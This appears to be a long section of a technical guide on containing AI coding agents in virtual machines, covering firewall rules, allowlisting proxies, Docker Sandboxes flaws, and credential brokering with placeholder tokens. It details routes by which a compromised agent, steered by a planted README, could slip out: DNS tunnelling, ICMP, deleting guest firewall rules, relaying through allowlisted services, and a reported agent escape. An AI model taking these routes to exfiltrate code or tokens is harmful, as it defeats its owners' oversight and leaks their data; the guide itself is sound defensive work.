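The owner must put these rules in two places, because a Linux firewall handles packets that pass through the host separately from packets addressed to the host itself. A rule on forwarded traffic protects the office file server but not a database on the host, which needs a rule on incoming traffic. The rules on incoming traffic must still let the guest get an address and look up names.

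DNS lookups can carry data, as in Ghosh's example of an agent that tunnelled through DNS. libvirt's network sends a guest's DNS queries to a small server on the host, which by default passes on any query it cannot answer. The host sends these queries itself, so a rule on forwarded traffic does not stop them. An owner who wants to close this path has to restrict the host's DNS server too.

The order of the rules also matters in iptables, the older Linux firewall tool. It applies the first rule that settles what happens to a packet, so the rules that block traffic must come before libvirt's rule that accepts every destination. Restarting libvirt can change that order. Order is less of a problem in nftables, the successor to iptables, because each program keeps its rules in its own table and a packet must pass every table. The libvirt developers note in the description of their nftables support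 that libvirt cannot override another program's refusal by adding an earlier rule.

#### Matching rules for IPv6

A rule written for IPv4 has no effect on IPv6 traffic. If an owner blocks 192.168.0.0/16 but leaves IPv6 open, the guest may still reach an office file server in that range at its IPv6 address.

libvirt also treats the two versions differently. On a NAT network with IPv6 addresses, it forwards IPv6 traffic without translation unless the owner asks for IPv6 NAT, an option since version 6.5.0. The guest then keeps its own address outside the host. libvirt's documentation says that NAT networks prohibit incoming connections, but describes routed networks, which also forward traffic without translation, as open to them. An owner who enables IPv6 should therefore try to connect to the guest from another machine before relying on the block. The simplest alternative is to give the guest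 no IPv6 address, if its work does not need one.

#### Rules that the guest cannot remove

The INNOQ developer put some of the firewall rules inside the guest to force all traffic through a filtering proxy on the host. These rules work only while the agent lacks administrator rights in the guest, and INNOQ warns that only the administrator should be able to change them. In an example configuration from metachris.dev, the guest's user can become administrator without a password, so an agent running as that user could delete any firewall rule in the guest. Withholding administrator rights helps against a careless agent, but it is a weak defence against a hostile one because recent Linux flaws let ordinary users become administrators.

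Rules on the host avoid the problem because root in the guest cannot change them. On the host, libvirt can attach a filter to each guest's virtual network card. The filter can block chosen IPv4 and IPv6 destinations, and a ready-made one stops the guest from forging its IP or MAC address. Owners who run several agents can also give each one its own virtual network, and libvirt's rules then reject new connections between those networks.

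These methods do not work for QEMU's user-mode network, because the guest's connections look like those of an ordinary program on the host. QEMU has an option that isolates the guest, but according to ccvm it blocks the internet as well as the host. ccvm describes a separate network namespace on the host as the only complete fix that preserves internet access, but does not yet implement it. Someone who needs such rules today would do better with libvirt's NAT network.

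Even a complete set of these rules leaves public sites reachable. The rules protect the owner's other machines and the host's cloud credentials, but not the source code, which the virtual machine can still send to an attacker's server at a public address.

### SideKernel's network switch

SideKernel falls between open NAT and a list of approved sites. It has a switch that blocks all outgoing traffic except connections to Anthropic's API, so Claude can keep working. The agent can turn the block on with a command inside the guest. It can also ask to turn the block off with a command, but Prasakis requires the user's explicit approval before traffic resumes.

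In the running example, the owner could leave the network open while the agent installs the dependencies, then block network access before the agent reads their documentation and repairs the test. If the agent then obeyed the planted README, its connection to the attacker's server would fail. The owner would not need to know the attacker's address or judge which sites are safe.

The switch offers no protection during installation, which is when the Nx script ran. It is also too coarse for the last step, because the agent needs GitHub to open the pull request, and the owner can grant that only by restoring access to everything. A malicious program left in the guest could wait until then to send out the source code. SideKernel shares the project folder with the Mac, so a cautious owner could leave the network blocked, review the changes, and open the pull request from the host.

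Prasakis tested whether five sandboxes could block outgoing traffic and then allow a chosen site, with the virtual machine monitor enforcing both. SideKernel, which Prasakis built, passed the first test but was the only one to fail the second. It has had no formal security review. He plans to replace SideKernel's switch with a proxy that can allow individual destinations.

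## The case for letting out only connections the host approves

The proxy Prasakis plans would reverse NAT's default by refusing every outgoing connection the host has not approved. Blocking rules cover only the destinations an owner already knows about, and an attacker can rent a new server at any time. Listing the destinations a job needs is much easier.

The allowlist can be short. The developer at INNOQ needed 12 entries for everyday work and rarely had to change them. The agents fetched packages and called model APIs, and they searched the web only when asked. For research, the developer uses a chatbot in a browser, which can read any page but has little private data to leak. The allowlist also reduces the number of untrusted pages the agent reads, so the agent is less likely to encounter a planted instruction.

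Docker has moved in the same direction. Docker once gave new sandboxes a policy that allowed all traffic except to private, loopback and similar addresses, much like NAT with a few firewall rules. Docker's *Policies*, a later page, describes a default that blocks web traffic unless a rule allows it. In Docker's *Local policy*, the owner chooses from three presets:

- Open allows all traffic.
- Balanced refuses traffic by default but allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services.
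- Locked Down refuses everything, including the model API, until the owner adds it.

Balanced is convenient, but some of its entries are broad. Since version 0.35.0 it has allowed every name under blob.core.windows.net, where each customer of Microsoft's cloud storage gets a name, so an attacker could get one by becoming a customer. Kits, which are packages of settings for a particular agent or tool, add more rules, and according to Docker's *AI governance*, each kit's author decides which destinations it allows. An owner should therefore print the complete list before starting a job. The agent in the running example needs only the package registry, the model API and GitHub, so the owner could start from Locked Down and add those.

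### Proxy settings that a program can ignore

An allowlist has no effect on traffic that bypasses the proxy. The weakest way to direct traffic through the proxy is to give programs in the guest its address, usually in the environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY. Common tools such as curl and git read these variables and send their web requests to the proxy, but a program can ignore them.

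shed, a tool that runs development sandboxes in virtual machines, works this way. shed's *Egress Control* calls the method "cooperative" and "NOT a security boundary". Traffic misses the proxy if a program connects directly, if it uses a protocol other than HTTP, or if a user removes the settings. shed's proxy also refuses private and metadata addresses, but direct connections avoid that check as well. A compromised agent that ignores the proxy can therefore reach everything it could reach on a plain NAT network.

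Well-behaved programs can miss the settings too. INNOQ's developer had to configure the build tool Gradle separately because it did not read the variables.

The method is still useful for finding out which connections a job needs. shed has an audit mode that allows connections to public sites and records the host and port of each one. An owner can run a trusted job in this mode and turn the record into an allowlist. shed's developers plan to force all traffic through the proxy in a later version.

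### A firewall that forces traffic through the proxy

INNOQ's developer added enforcement by running Squid, a widely used proxy program, on the Mac that hosts the guest. Squid accepts only CONNECT requests, in which a program asks a proxy to open a tunnel to a named host and then sends encrypted data through it. Squid checks the name against the allowlist and drops the request if the name isn't listed or the port is not 443. It never decrypts the traffic.

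Inside the guest, nftables blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy and a few other destinations. A program that ignores the proxy settings gets no connection. The developer confirmed this by switching the settings off and trying to reach a site outside the list.

The strength of this arrangement depends on its exceptions. The developer's rules allowed DNS queries to any server, which left name lookups as a way to send data out. The developer intends to close that gap. The rules also disappeared at the first reboot, so the developer wrote a service that reapplies them when the guest starts and shows a flashing warning if it fails. Cutting off the network on failure would have been safer, but Lima's command line reaches the guest over that network, and the attempt locked the developer out. The warning alerts anyone watching the screen but does not stop an agent working unattended.

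A firewall can also miss traffic from containers inside the guest. *Networking*, part of the documentation for a sandbox called airlock, describes an earlier design with this fault. A firewall rule redirected connections from the guest's own programs to the proxy, but it did not apply to packets from containers, which the kernel treated as forwarded traffic. The developers replaced the rule with a virtual network device that serves as the guest's default route, so the device receives packets from containers too.

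INNOQ's rules also sit inside the guest, where an agent with administrator rights could change them. Docker enforces its rules on the host, so even an agent with full control of the guest can't change them. All outgoing TCP traffic, which carries web requests and most other connections, passes through a proxy on the host. Programs configured to use the proxy connect to it directly, and a second, transparent proxy handles connections from other programs.

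### A guest with no network card

In Tracekit Box, the guest's only channel to the host is vsock, so there is no ordinary network for a firewall to filter. Programs in the guest need proxy settings to find the forwarder, which passes their requests to the host proxy. A program that ignores these settings cannot connect to anything, and a compromised agent that deletes the forwarder loses its own access.

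The guest also cannot send DNS queries or any other traffic over UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP. This closes several routes out of the guest, but it breaks some legitimate tools. Ghosh supports only HTTP and HTTPS, so a job that normally uploads code over SSH has to use HTTPS instead.

airlock keeps more programs working with a similar design. Its guest has no real network card either, and its virtual device passes every TCP connection to the host over vsock. When a program looks up a name, a small server in the guest returns a made-up address and remembers which name it represents. The host receives the name, applies the policy and does the real lookup. Programs need no proxy settings because the guest appears to have an ordinary network.

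However, airlock allows every connection by default. Its strong enforcement mechanism restricts no connections until the owner chooses the deny-by-default policy.

For a hostile agent, the choice is between a guest with no network card and a host-enforced proxy like Docker's. The guest without a card is safer because its designers don't have to anticipate every kind of traffic. A firewall inside the guest suits a careless agent that lacks administrator rights. Proxy settings alone provide only a record of connections.

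### One connection through Tracekit Box

Suppose the agent installs a dependency from registry.npmjs.org, which the owner has put on the allowlist. The connection goes through these steps:

1. The program in the guest asks for registry.npmjs.org on port 443, and the forwarder sends that name to the host proxy. The guest does not look up the address, so a compromised agent cannot hide data in its own DNS queries.
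2. The proxy compares the name and port with the allowlist. This stops the agent from contacting a server of its own choice. An entry without a port covers only ports 443 and 80, so approval of a website does not open other services on the same machine.
3. The proxy looks up the name once, on the host. The guest therefore cannot supply a false address for an approved name.
4. The proxy refuses the connection if the address is private, loopback, link-local, a metadata address or one of the host's own. This protects internal services from a public name that its owner has pointed at a private address.
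5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, without a second lookup. Otherwise the name's owner could give a harmless address for the check and a private one for the connection, a trick known as DNS rebinding.
6. The program begins the TLS handshake, and its opening message contains the name of the server it wants. The proxy forwards the message only if that name matches the host in step 1. This stops a program from getting approval for one site and then asking for another site at the same address.

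The signer makes and records its decision between steps 4 and 5. A request for the metadata address fails before that point, so a mistaken approval cannot let it through.

#### When the host is not on the list

The order changes if the agent asks to connect to the attacker's server. The signer decides first, then a person on the host, and the proxy looks up the server's name only after both have approved. An earlier lookup would send the name, and any data the agent had encoded in it, to the domain's own DNS servers even if the person later refused.

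The person approves requests with a command on the host, which nothing in the guest can run. Each guest can have at most 16 requests waiting and open at most 30 a minute, which makes it harder for a compromised agent to hide a harmful request among hundreds of others. The person can approve one connection or allow the destination host until the guest stops. NVIDIA advises approving each exception individually, which favours approving one connection at a time.

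In practice, the allowlist and the person who approves connections do most of the filtering. In Ghosh's demonstration, the signer's default rules flagged all 39 connections and allowed every one, so the flags did not help distinguish harmless connections from suspicious ones. The connection to a host outside the allowlist failed because nobody approved it.

#### Limits of the address and name checks

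The address check depends on a complete list of forbidden ranges. Two of the nine faults Ghosh found by fuzzing were gaps in that list. One special range was missing, and a rule for a block of IPv6 addresses did not cover the IPv4 addresses that can be embedded in them. Ghosh has fixed both. On many cloud machines, the host also has a public address that its network settings do not show, so the owner has to add that address by hand.

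Crabbox and shed use the same sequence of one lookup, one check and a connection to the checked address. Both do this in a program on the owner's machine. Use of the proxy is optional in shed, so its check protects only against programs that use it.

The TLS check is limited because one server can host many websites. The connection setup includes a host name, and the encrypted web request includes one again. According to Vercel, which rents out sandboxes, a domain allowlist controls the host name negotiated for the connection but not the site the request reaches. Some shared servers refuse a request if the two names differ, while others deliver it to the site named in the request.

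Ghosh lists this mismatch among the weaknesses that Tracekit Box closes, but by default the proxy reads the contents of only the HTTPS connections it may add a secret to. For the rest, it reads only the host, port and server name, so it cannot detect the mismatch. An owner can set it to read every allowed HTTPS connection, but this breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. The proxy also refuses handshakes that encrypt the server name, which can affect Chromium-based browsers.

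Ghosh tested the main steps on real hardware, using one scripted check for each case. A package installation succeeded, the proxy blocked the metadata address, and a request to an unlisted host waited for approval and then failed. No capable agent has yet tried to find its own way out of Tracekit Box, so the tests show that the steps work as designed but not how well they resist a persistent attacker.

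### Rules that covered only some of the traffic

Docker Sandboxes has had two publicly recorded security flaws (CVEs) that let outgoing traffic bypass the owner's rules. Both scored 5.7 out of 10 for severity, and Docker fixed them in version 0.33.0. When Docker published them in June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either.

#### Name lookups outside the policy

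Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that, from version 0.13.0, Docker applied the allowlist to web traffic but not to DNS. A server on each sandbox network forwarded every DNS query to the host without checking the policy, so a compromised agent could send data out inside the names it looked up. Docker credits the discovery to Sophie Lemos, an outside researcher.

Khan (2026), in *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had*, independently found the same gap in version 0.31.1. Khan looked up a site that the policy blocked and got an address for it. The web request to that site failed, but the lookup had already left the sandbox.

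Docker closed the gap by applying the network policy to lookups, except for names that refer to the guest itself. In August, Docker (2026) corrected the check to also accept hosts that the owner allows only on an unusual port. The DNS tunnelling that OpenAI reported in September 2026 relied on the same kind of gap.

#### A block that disappeared after a restart

OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker's blocking of ICMP, the protocol that the ping command uses to test whether a machine is reachable. Docker blocked ICMP when it created a sandbox's network, but did not reapply the block when its background service restarted and rebuilt the network from saved data. A compromised agent could then probe other machines or send data out in ICMP messages, regardless of the allowlist. The flaw affected versions from 0.14.0, and Docker (2026) found it internally. The fix keeps the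 block in place after restarts.

INNOQ's firewall rules failed in the same way when the guest rebooted. Docker had a related fault with incoming connections, which it fixed in version 0.53.0 so that a port the owner has closed stays closed after the sandbox restarts (Docker, 2026).

The general remedy is to apply every rule at each start and refuse traffic if that fails. Tracekit Box will not start without its signer, and it refuses new connections if the signer stops responding. After each restart, an owner can also test from inside the guest that permitted traffic gets through and forbidden traffic is blocked.

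In shed, blocking a destination doesn't close connections that are already open to it. An owner who tightens the network rules because something looks wrong should therefore also restart the guest.

#### Docker's current rules

The table compares Docker Sandboxes before the fixes with its current documentation.

| Traffic | Before version 0.33.0 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The proxy applies the allowlist | The proxy applies the allowlist |
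| Other TCP connections | Khan could reach any port tested on an allowed host | A policy rule must match the destination |
| DNS lookups | The sandbox's DNS server forwards any name | The sandbox's DNS server applies the policy |
| UDP | Blocked | Off by default; an experimental option allows it under the policy |
| ICMP | Blocked until a restart | Blocked |

The documentation now covers each kind of traffic that the two flaws exposed. It does not resolve Khan's finding about ports, because a rule can match a host without limiting the port. Docker's rules can name a port, so an owner who wants to allow only web access should name one. Docker's command for testing the policy assumes port 443 when given only a host name, so the owner has to specify any other port to test it.

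The UDP entry is a reason to repeat such tests after an upgrade. *Local policy* stated that no rule could unblock UDP, but a later version added an option to allow it. Each new kind of traffic needs its own check, and a guest without a network card avoids most of this work.

### Allowed services that fetch for their callers

An allowlist entry can let an agent reach servers that are not on the list. Some services fetch material from other servers for their callers, so an agent that can contact one can use it as a relay.

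The Go module proxy, proxy.golang.org, is an example. It is a public service that supplies packages, called modules, for the Go programming language. A module's name normally begins with a domain name, which the service uses to find the code. If the service does not have the module, it fetches it from there. An agent allowed to contact only this service can therefore make it send a request to a server the agent chooses, and that request can carry some of the project's data.

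None of the six steps in Tracekit Box detects this, because the host name is on the allowlist, the address is public, and the TLS server name matches. Ghosh warns about the problem in the documentation, where the only suggested fix is a smaller allowlist. For example, the owner of a Go project could download the modules before the agent starts, then leave the module proxy off the list.

A security flaw can also turn an ordinary service into a relay, as happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped through a service on their allowlist. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an allowlist gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over". It recommends four rules for services such as a company's own package proxy, which supplies packages from public registries to machines inside the company:

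- Block the functions that a build job never uses, such as administration and configuration.
- Limit the service's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Monitor it for unusual activity, such as long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages, or any use of an administrative function.
- Treat every internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

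The limit on outgoing connections is the most valuable of these because it works even if the service has an unknown flaw. If a package proxy can reach only two registries, an attacker who takes it over gains access to those registries and whatever the proxy stores. Monitoring can shorten an attack, but someone has to notice the alert and respond.

An owner can apply these rules only to services they control. For a public registry, the owner's only choice is whether to put it on the list. The owner does control the host proxy, so GitLab's fourth rule applies to it directly. The proxy reads data from hostile code and can connect to the whole internet, so a serious flaw in it could defeat the allowlist. On a machine that only runs agents, a separate firewall could restrict the host's own connections as a second barrier. That is harder on a laptop also used to browse the web.

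### Who the agent contacts and what it sends

An allowlist limits the agent to approved services, so it blocks a connection to an attacker's server that plain NAT would forward. That makes it the better default for an agent that may be hostile, as long as the guest can't bypass it.

The list does not filter what an approved service sends back. The planted README reached the agent through the package registry, which was on the list because the job needed it. INNOQ's developer accepts the risk that an approved registry could also deliver a malicious package.

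The list also doesn't restrict what the agent sends, so the agent could still send the private source code to GitHub, perhaps under another person's account. Tracekit Box can read that request because it has to insert the token, but it checks for misplaced credentials, not stolen code.

More detailed rules can narrow this gap. Docker's policy can also filter web requests by path and parameters, which could limit an agent to one repository on GitHub. Such a rule still cannot detect private information in the text of a pull request. It also requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which it must already do to replace a placeholder with a real token.

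## The case for fake tokens swapped at a host proxy

A proxy that can read a request to GitHub can also add the token to it, so the guest never needs to hold the real token. This is called credential brokering.

A GitHub token is a bearer credential, so GitHub accepts it from anyone who presents it. If the agent can read the token, so can the programs it starts, and any of them can send a copy to any server the guest can reach. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that whoever receives the copy can keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped. An allowlist that includes GitHub would not have stopped the Nx script from uploading the tokens it stole to GitHub.

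Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route. If the real token stays outside the guest, a compromised agent can still use it through the proxy but can't steal it.

This protection holds even if the network rules are weak. Varlock's *smolvm* explains how to use the Varlock credential proxy with smolvm, a tool that runs microVMs. In the basic setup, a program in the guest can bypass the proxy and connect to the internet directly. A compromised agent could send out the source code that way, but its requests would carry only the placeholder instead of the real credential. The owner has to avoid smolvm's own options that copy real secrets into the guest.

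### Who has adopted the design

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host that looks up the real key and writes it into the request, while the guest has only a marker such as `proxy-managed`. Docker calls this marker a sentinel, and other products call it a "decoy" or "phantom token". OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, also puts a placeholder in the agent's environment variables, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*.

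With Vercel and Cloudflare, another company that rents out sandboxes, the guest doesn't need a placeholder and sends its requests without a token. Vercel adds or replaces the header on requests to domains the owner has configured. In an example from Cloudflare (2026), a short function outside the sandbox adds the header to every request for github.com. The owner writes this function, so it can also give each sandbox a different credential.

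Anthropic's Managed Agents is a hosted service that runs agents for developers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the harness, the program that calls the model, often runs in the same container as the code the agent executes, alongside the owner's credentials. Managed Agents runs the harness and the code separately. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* quotes Anthropic's description of a dedicated proxy that adds the credentials, so that "the harness is never made aware" of them. Infisical makes its own broker, so it has an interest in promoting the design. Developers can also run the service's tools in Vercel's microVMs, and Vercel adds the key for the session outside the microVM.

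SideKernel's proxy is narrower, because it handles only Claude's credentials. Prasakis leaves other secrets to future work, so in the running example the owner would have to put the real GitHub token in the guest or open the pull request from the Mac. Claude's credentials also enter the guest if the owner first signs in there. SideKernel then saves them in the Mac's keychain and deletes the guest's copy, but a hostile program already in the guest might read them first. Signing in on the Mac beforehand avoids this, because SideKernel then uses the existing login.

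These accounts conflict with a comparison table in Ghosh's paper on Tracekit Box. The table groups OpenShell with E2B, microsandbox and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, and gives them all a dash for keeping keys out of the sandbox. NVIDIA's documentation contradicts this for OpenShell, and its *Providers v2* confirms that the newer version still uses placeholders. NVIDIA's short summary, *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026), is less clear because it describes credentials being injected into the sandbox during setup. Ghosh's caption limits the table to typical deployments, but OpenShell ordinarily supplies credentials through placeholders, so the dash appears to be wrong for OpenShell.

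The dash is more accurate for other members of the group. The sandbox taxonomy found that an agent in E2B can read its owner's keys as environment variables. Prasakis found no built-in secret store in microsandbox.

### The pull request, from placeholder to real token

Before the job starts, the owner gives Tracekit Box the GitHub token under the name GH and binds it to api.github.com. A binding restricts a credential to named hosts, and Ghosh also limits the credential to one header, normally Authorization. The guest gets an environment variable, GH, containing a random placeholder.

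Ghosh also tries to stop the real token from entering the guest by accident. Tracekit Box leaves credential files such as .env and .npmrc out of the guest's copy of the project. It won't start if the token appears in any other project file, in an environment variable or on the command line.

When the agent has fixed the test, it sends this request. The names and tokens here are made up.

```
POST /repos/example-org/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
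Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer tkbox_GH_4f1c09a27be65d3880c2e91f7a3b6d54
Accept-Encoding: gzip
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix failing date test", "head": "fix-date", "base": "main"}
```

The request that leaves the host looks like this:

```
POST /repos/example-org/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer ghp_EXAMPLE_REAL_TOKEN
Accept-Encoding: identity
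Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix failing date test", "head": "fix-date", "base": "main"}
```

The exchange takes seven steps:

1. The program in the guest asks the proxy for a tunnel to api.github.com on port 443. The proxy makes the same host, address and approval checks as it does for a package download.
2. The program starts a TLS handshake and expects GitHub's certificate. The owner has bound a secret to this host, so the proxy answers the handshake itself, with its own certificate for api.github.com. The guest trusts the authority that signed this certificate, so the program continues, and the proxy can read the request. This is TLS interception.
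3. The proxy checks that the decrypted request also names api.github.com as its host, so that a shared server can't pass the token to a different site.
4. The proxy looks for the placeholder, which may appear only in the Authorization header. If it appears anywhere else, the proxy refuses the request and records the attempt. It also refuses a request in which the guest has supplied the real token, since the guest should not have it.
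5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. It records the secret's name and the host, but never the token itself. It also asks GitHub for an uncompressed reply, which it can search.
6. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to GitHub and verifies GitHub's certificate. The program in the guest can't do this because it sees only the proxy's certificate. If the proxy skipped this check, an attacker on the network could pose as GitHub and collect the real token.
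7. GitHub opens the pull request and replies. The proxy masks any copy of the token in the reply and passes the rest to the guest.

In Ghosh's scripted checks, a test server received the real value in the bound header, and the proxy blocked a second request that had the placeholder in a different header. In the recorded demonstration, GitHub accepted a request in which the proxy had swapped the placeholder for the real value. The proxy code that does this swapping and blocking has had flaws.

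The model API key works the same way. In Tracekit Box, the agent program uses the placeholder as its key, and the owner binds the real key to the model provider's host. OpenShell can instead give the agent a local address, inference.local, for its model calls. A router outside the sandbox removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one.

### A certificate authority for each guest

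A program accepts a server's certificate only if an authority the program trusts has signed it. No public authority should issue a developer's laptop a certificate for api.github.com, so the sandbox creates its own authority and adds it to the list the guest trusts.

Anyone who has the private key of such an authority can make a certificate for any website, and every machine that trusts the authority will accept it. If all of an owner's guests shared one authority, a single stolen key would expose every guest's traffic.

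Vercel creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops, according to Tuttle. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains where the owner has asked it to add a header or forward the request. Other permitted connections stay encrypted to their destination.

Ghosh also creates a separate certificate authority for each guest. The authority's certificate has a name constraints field, which lists the hosts it can vouch for, and Ghosh includes only those with a bound secret. Someone who stole the authority's key could imitate GitHub's API to that guest, but programs that check the constraints would reject a false certificate for the package registry. The constraints also prevent a mistake in the proxy's settings from quietly exposing the guest's other traffic.

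The private key must stay on the host. Tracekit Box sends the guest only the certificate, which programs need to verify signatures but cannot use to create them. The owner should also never add a sandbox's certificate authority to the host's trusted list, because a stolen key could then expose the owner's browser.

### Three ways to add the credential

Brokers differ mainly in what they look for in a request and how much of it they change. The table compares three methods.

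| | Overwrite one header | Replace the placeholder anywhere | Replace it in one header and block it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Docker's stored secrets | Infisical's Agent Vault | Tracekit Box |
| Request without a placeholder | Gets the credential | Gets no credential | Gets no credential |
| Service that expects its key in the web address or body | Does not work | Works | Does not work |
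| Placeholder in the text of a pull request | GitHub receives the placeholder | GitHub receives the real token | The proxy refuses the request |
| Attacker's own token in the same header | The proxy overwrites it | GitHub receives it | GitHub receives it |

#### Overwriting one header

Docker uses this method for common services such as GitHub and the main model providers. The proxy recognises the destination and writes the real key into the right header, regardless of what the guest put there. The guest has a placeholder only because some agents won't start without a key. Vercel and Cloudflare add headers in much the same way.

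This is the easiest method for programs in the guest, but every HTTPS request to GitHub has the owner's permissions, even one from a malicious package that never looked for a token. In practice, the other methods are only slightly stricter, because any program that inherits the agent's environment variables can read the placeholder and use it.

Overwriting tokens can block one way of stealing source code. An attacker could plant an instruction containing their own GitHub token, so that the agent uploads the code to the attacker's account. Docker's proxy would replace that token with the owner's, and the upload would fail unless the owner could write to that account. The agent could still publish the code under the owner's name.

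#### Replacing the placeholder anywhere

An earlier page, Docker's *Credentials*, describes a second method, called custom secrets, for services that don't fit the first. The proxy replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared in traffic to the chosen domain, including the body of a request. Infisical still uses this method in Agent Vault, its open-source broker. Because the same rule works for a header, a web address or any other part of a request, the broker doesn't need to know how each service expects to receive its key.

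Replacing the placeholder wherever it appears in a request is dangerous, because requests also contain text that the service will store or display. If a compromised agent puts the placeholder in a pull request's description, the proxy will put the real token there. Masking GitHub's reply might hide the token from the agent, but not from other people who can read the pull request. The proxy can prevent this by replacing the placeholder only in the field where the service expects a credential.

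OpenShell takes a middle course, replacing placeholders in headers, in the path of a web address and in its query parameters (the values after the question mark). Some services require the key in the address. Telegram, for example, expects a bot's key in the path. This is riskier than putting the key in a header, because servers often log addresses. OpenShell also handles Basic authentication, in which a program joins a user name and password and encodes them in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A proxy that searches only for the original placeholder would miss the encoded one.

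*Providers* rules out changes to request bodies, but NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* mentions a separate setting that rewrites credentials in them. An owner should check that this setting is off for any service that publishes what it receives.

#### Replacing it in one header and blocking it elsewhere

Ghosh's method allows the fewest uses of the real token. It doesn't work for Telegram or any other service that expects its key outside a header. This limitation doesn't affect GitHub or most model APIs, which accept keys in headers.

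Docker has since moved partway towards it. The proxy now substitutes a custom secret for its placeholder only in request headers the owner names or in a default set of headers, and no longer in bodies. If the placeholder appears in another header, the proxy sends it on unchanged, which keeps the real token safe but gives the owner no warning.

If the agent may be hostile, the best of the three is to replace the placeholder in one header and block it elsewhere. The proxy could also refuse any request to GitHub whose Authorization header lacks the expected placeholder. Like overwriting the header, this would stop an agent from using an attacker's token there. Ghosh's rules cover only the placeholder and the real value, so they would let such a token through.

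### Which hosts can receive the token

A header rule is useful only if the list of hosts is short. Docker's built-in GitHub service covers six domains, including the API and the sites for raw files and gists. The call that opens the pull request needs only api.github.com. Each additional host also receives the token and could expose it by mistake.

Ghosh requires exact host names. Docker's custom secrets also accept wildcards, which cover every name under a domain. Wildcards are convenient for a company's own domain but dangerous on a shared one, where a stranger can register a name and receive the token. Until version 0.51.0, Docker allowed custom secrets with no destination. It now substitutes such secrets only after the owner adds a host.

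Each credential also needs to be bound to a specific host. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* describes a platform that restricts every key to the one host that accepts it, so an agent can't use an outside tool's key with the model provider.

A container registry can influence where the proxy sends a stored password. The registry may tell the program to fetch a temporary token from a separate login server, and the proxy must decide whether to send the password there. Docker accepts login servers on the registry's own host and a few well-known pairings of registry and login server. For any other login server, the owner must enter the exact host and path in advance. Without that rule, a malicious registry could direct the password to any server.

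Kits from outside Docker's own collection need the owner's approval for each credential and each domain that will receive it. Keys and OAuth logins need separate approval. If nobody is there to approve a credential, the sandbox starts without it.

### Where the host keeps the real token

Brokering moves the token from the guest to the host, which then has to protect it. Docker stores secrets in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain, it falls back to a file protected only by permissions, which any program running as the same user can read.

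Docker can also fetch a secret when the proxy needs it, either from a password manager or by running a command that the owner supplies, such as one that asks GitHub's own tool on the host for its current token. Docker keeps the result for 55 minutes by default. This saves the owner from storing a second copy, but the host then runs a command as part of a request from the guest. Docker warns owners to keep that command, and every file it loads, out of folders that the guest can write to, because an agent that could edit them could run its own code on the host.

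Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine, so that an escape from the sandbox doesn't expose the credentials, but keeping that machine close to the agent, so that hundreds of small requests don't slow down. The separation matters most when the agent runs in a container, as in the host proxy setup that Upstash's *Attach Headers* describes.

A broker that holds real credentials should accept connections only from the agents it serves. If it listened on a public address, strangers could use it to make authenticated requests in the owner's name.

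### When a service repeats the token in its reply

A service sometimes includes the request's headers in an error message. The reply would then carry the real token into the guest, and checks on outgoing traffic would not catch it. Redaction, the masking in step 7 of the example, is meant to prevent this.

The service may encode the token, so Ghosh searches for the original value, its hexadecimal and base64 forms, and the forms used in web addresses and JSON. A mask of the same length replaces each match, so the length stated in the reply's headers stays correct. The proxy refuses partial replies, because the search would miss a token split across two of them. It also refuses WebSocket connections to these hosts, because they would let data flow outside the usual request and reply.

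Docker's proxy masks similar forms but does not inspect WebSocket messages. Docker acknowledges that a service could still reveal a secret, for example by splitting it between two fields. Custom secrets must have at least eight characters, presumably because shorter strings turn up by chance in ordinary text.

The proxy masks tokens in replies only when it has inserted a custom secret. It doesn't mask tokens from Docker's stored secrets, the method Docker recommends, and OpenShell doesn't change replies either. The risk is probably small with GitHub, since a major service is unlikely to repeat its callers' tokens in replies, but an owner can't assume the same of a little-known service or an internal test server. Sending the token only to hosts that have no reason to repeat it is better protection than filtering, since no filter can recognise every transformation of a token.

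### A misplaced placeholder as an alarm

A placeholder has one proper use, so if it turns up in a different header or in the text of a pull request, either a program has made a mistake or something in the guest is trying to send a credential out. Ghosh blocks the request and records the secret's name, the host and the reason. If Tracekit Box can't save that record, it stops the guest.

The signal is fairly clear because Ghosh's placeholder contains 32 random hexadecimal digits, which ordinary text would not contain by chance. Docker's fixed marker, `proxy-managed`, is much less useful as an alarm because it is the same in every sandbox and appears in public documentation. An alert can still have an innocent cause, such as a crash report that includes all environment variables. An owner should treat it as a reason to stop the guest and investigate, and the alarm works only if someone is reading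 the record.

OpenShell rejects a request if it finds a placeholder that it can't replace. NVIDIA presents this as a way to keep placeholders out of servers' logs, but the error can also alert an owner. The check works only where the proxy decrypts traffic, so placeholders on other connections pass through unnoticed. By default, Tracekit Box likewise misses fake tokens sent to HTTPS hosts without a bound secret. A compromised agent could also recognise Tracekit Box's tokens by their `tkbox_` prefix and avoid using them. Varlock's placeholder for an Anthropic key begins like a real key, which makes it less obvious and satisfies programs that check the format.

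A honeytoken is a different kind of fake credential. Its owner plants it where no legitimate program should use it, such as in an old settings file, so any attempt to use it suggests an intruder. The service that issued it can usually alert the owner, even if the thief tries it weeks later from another country. If a thief tries a placeholder from another machine, GitHub doesn't recognize it and rejects it without alerting the owner.

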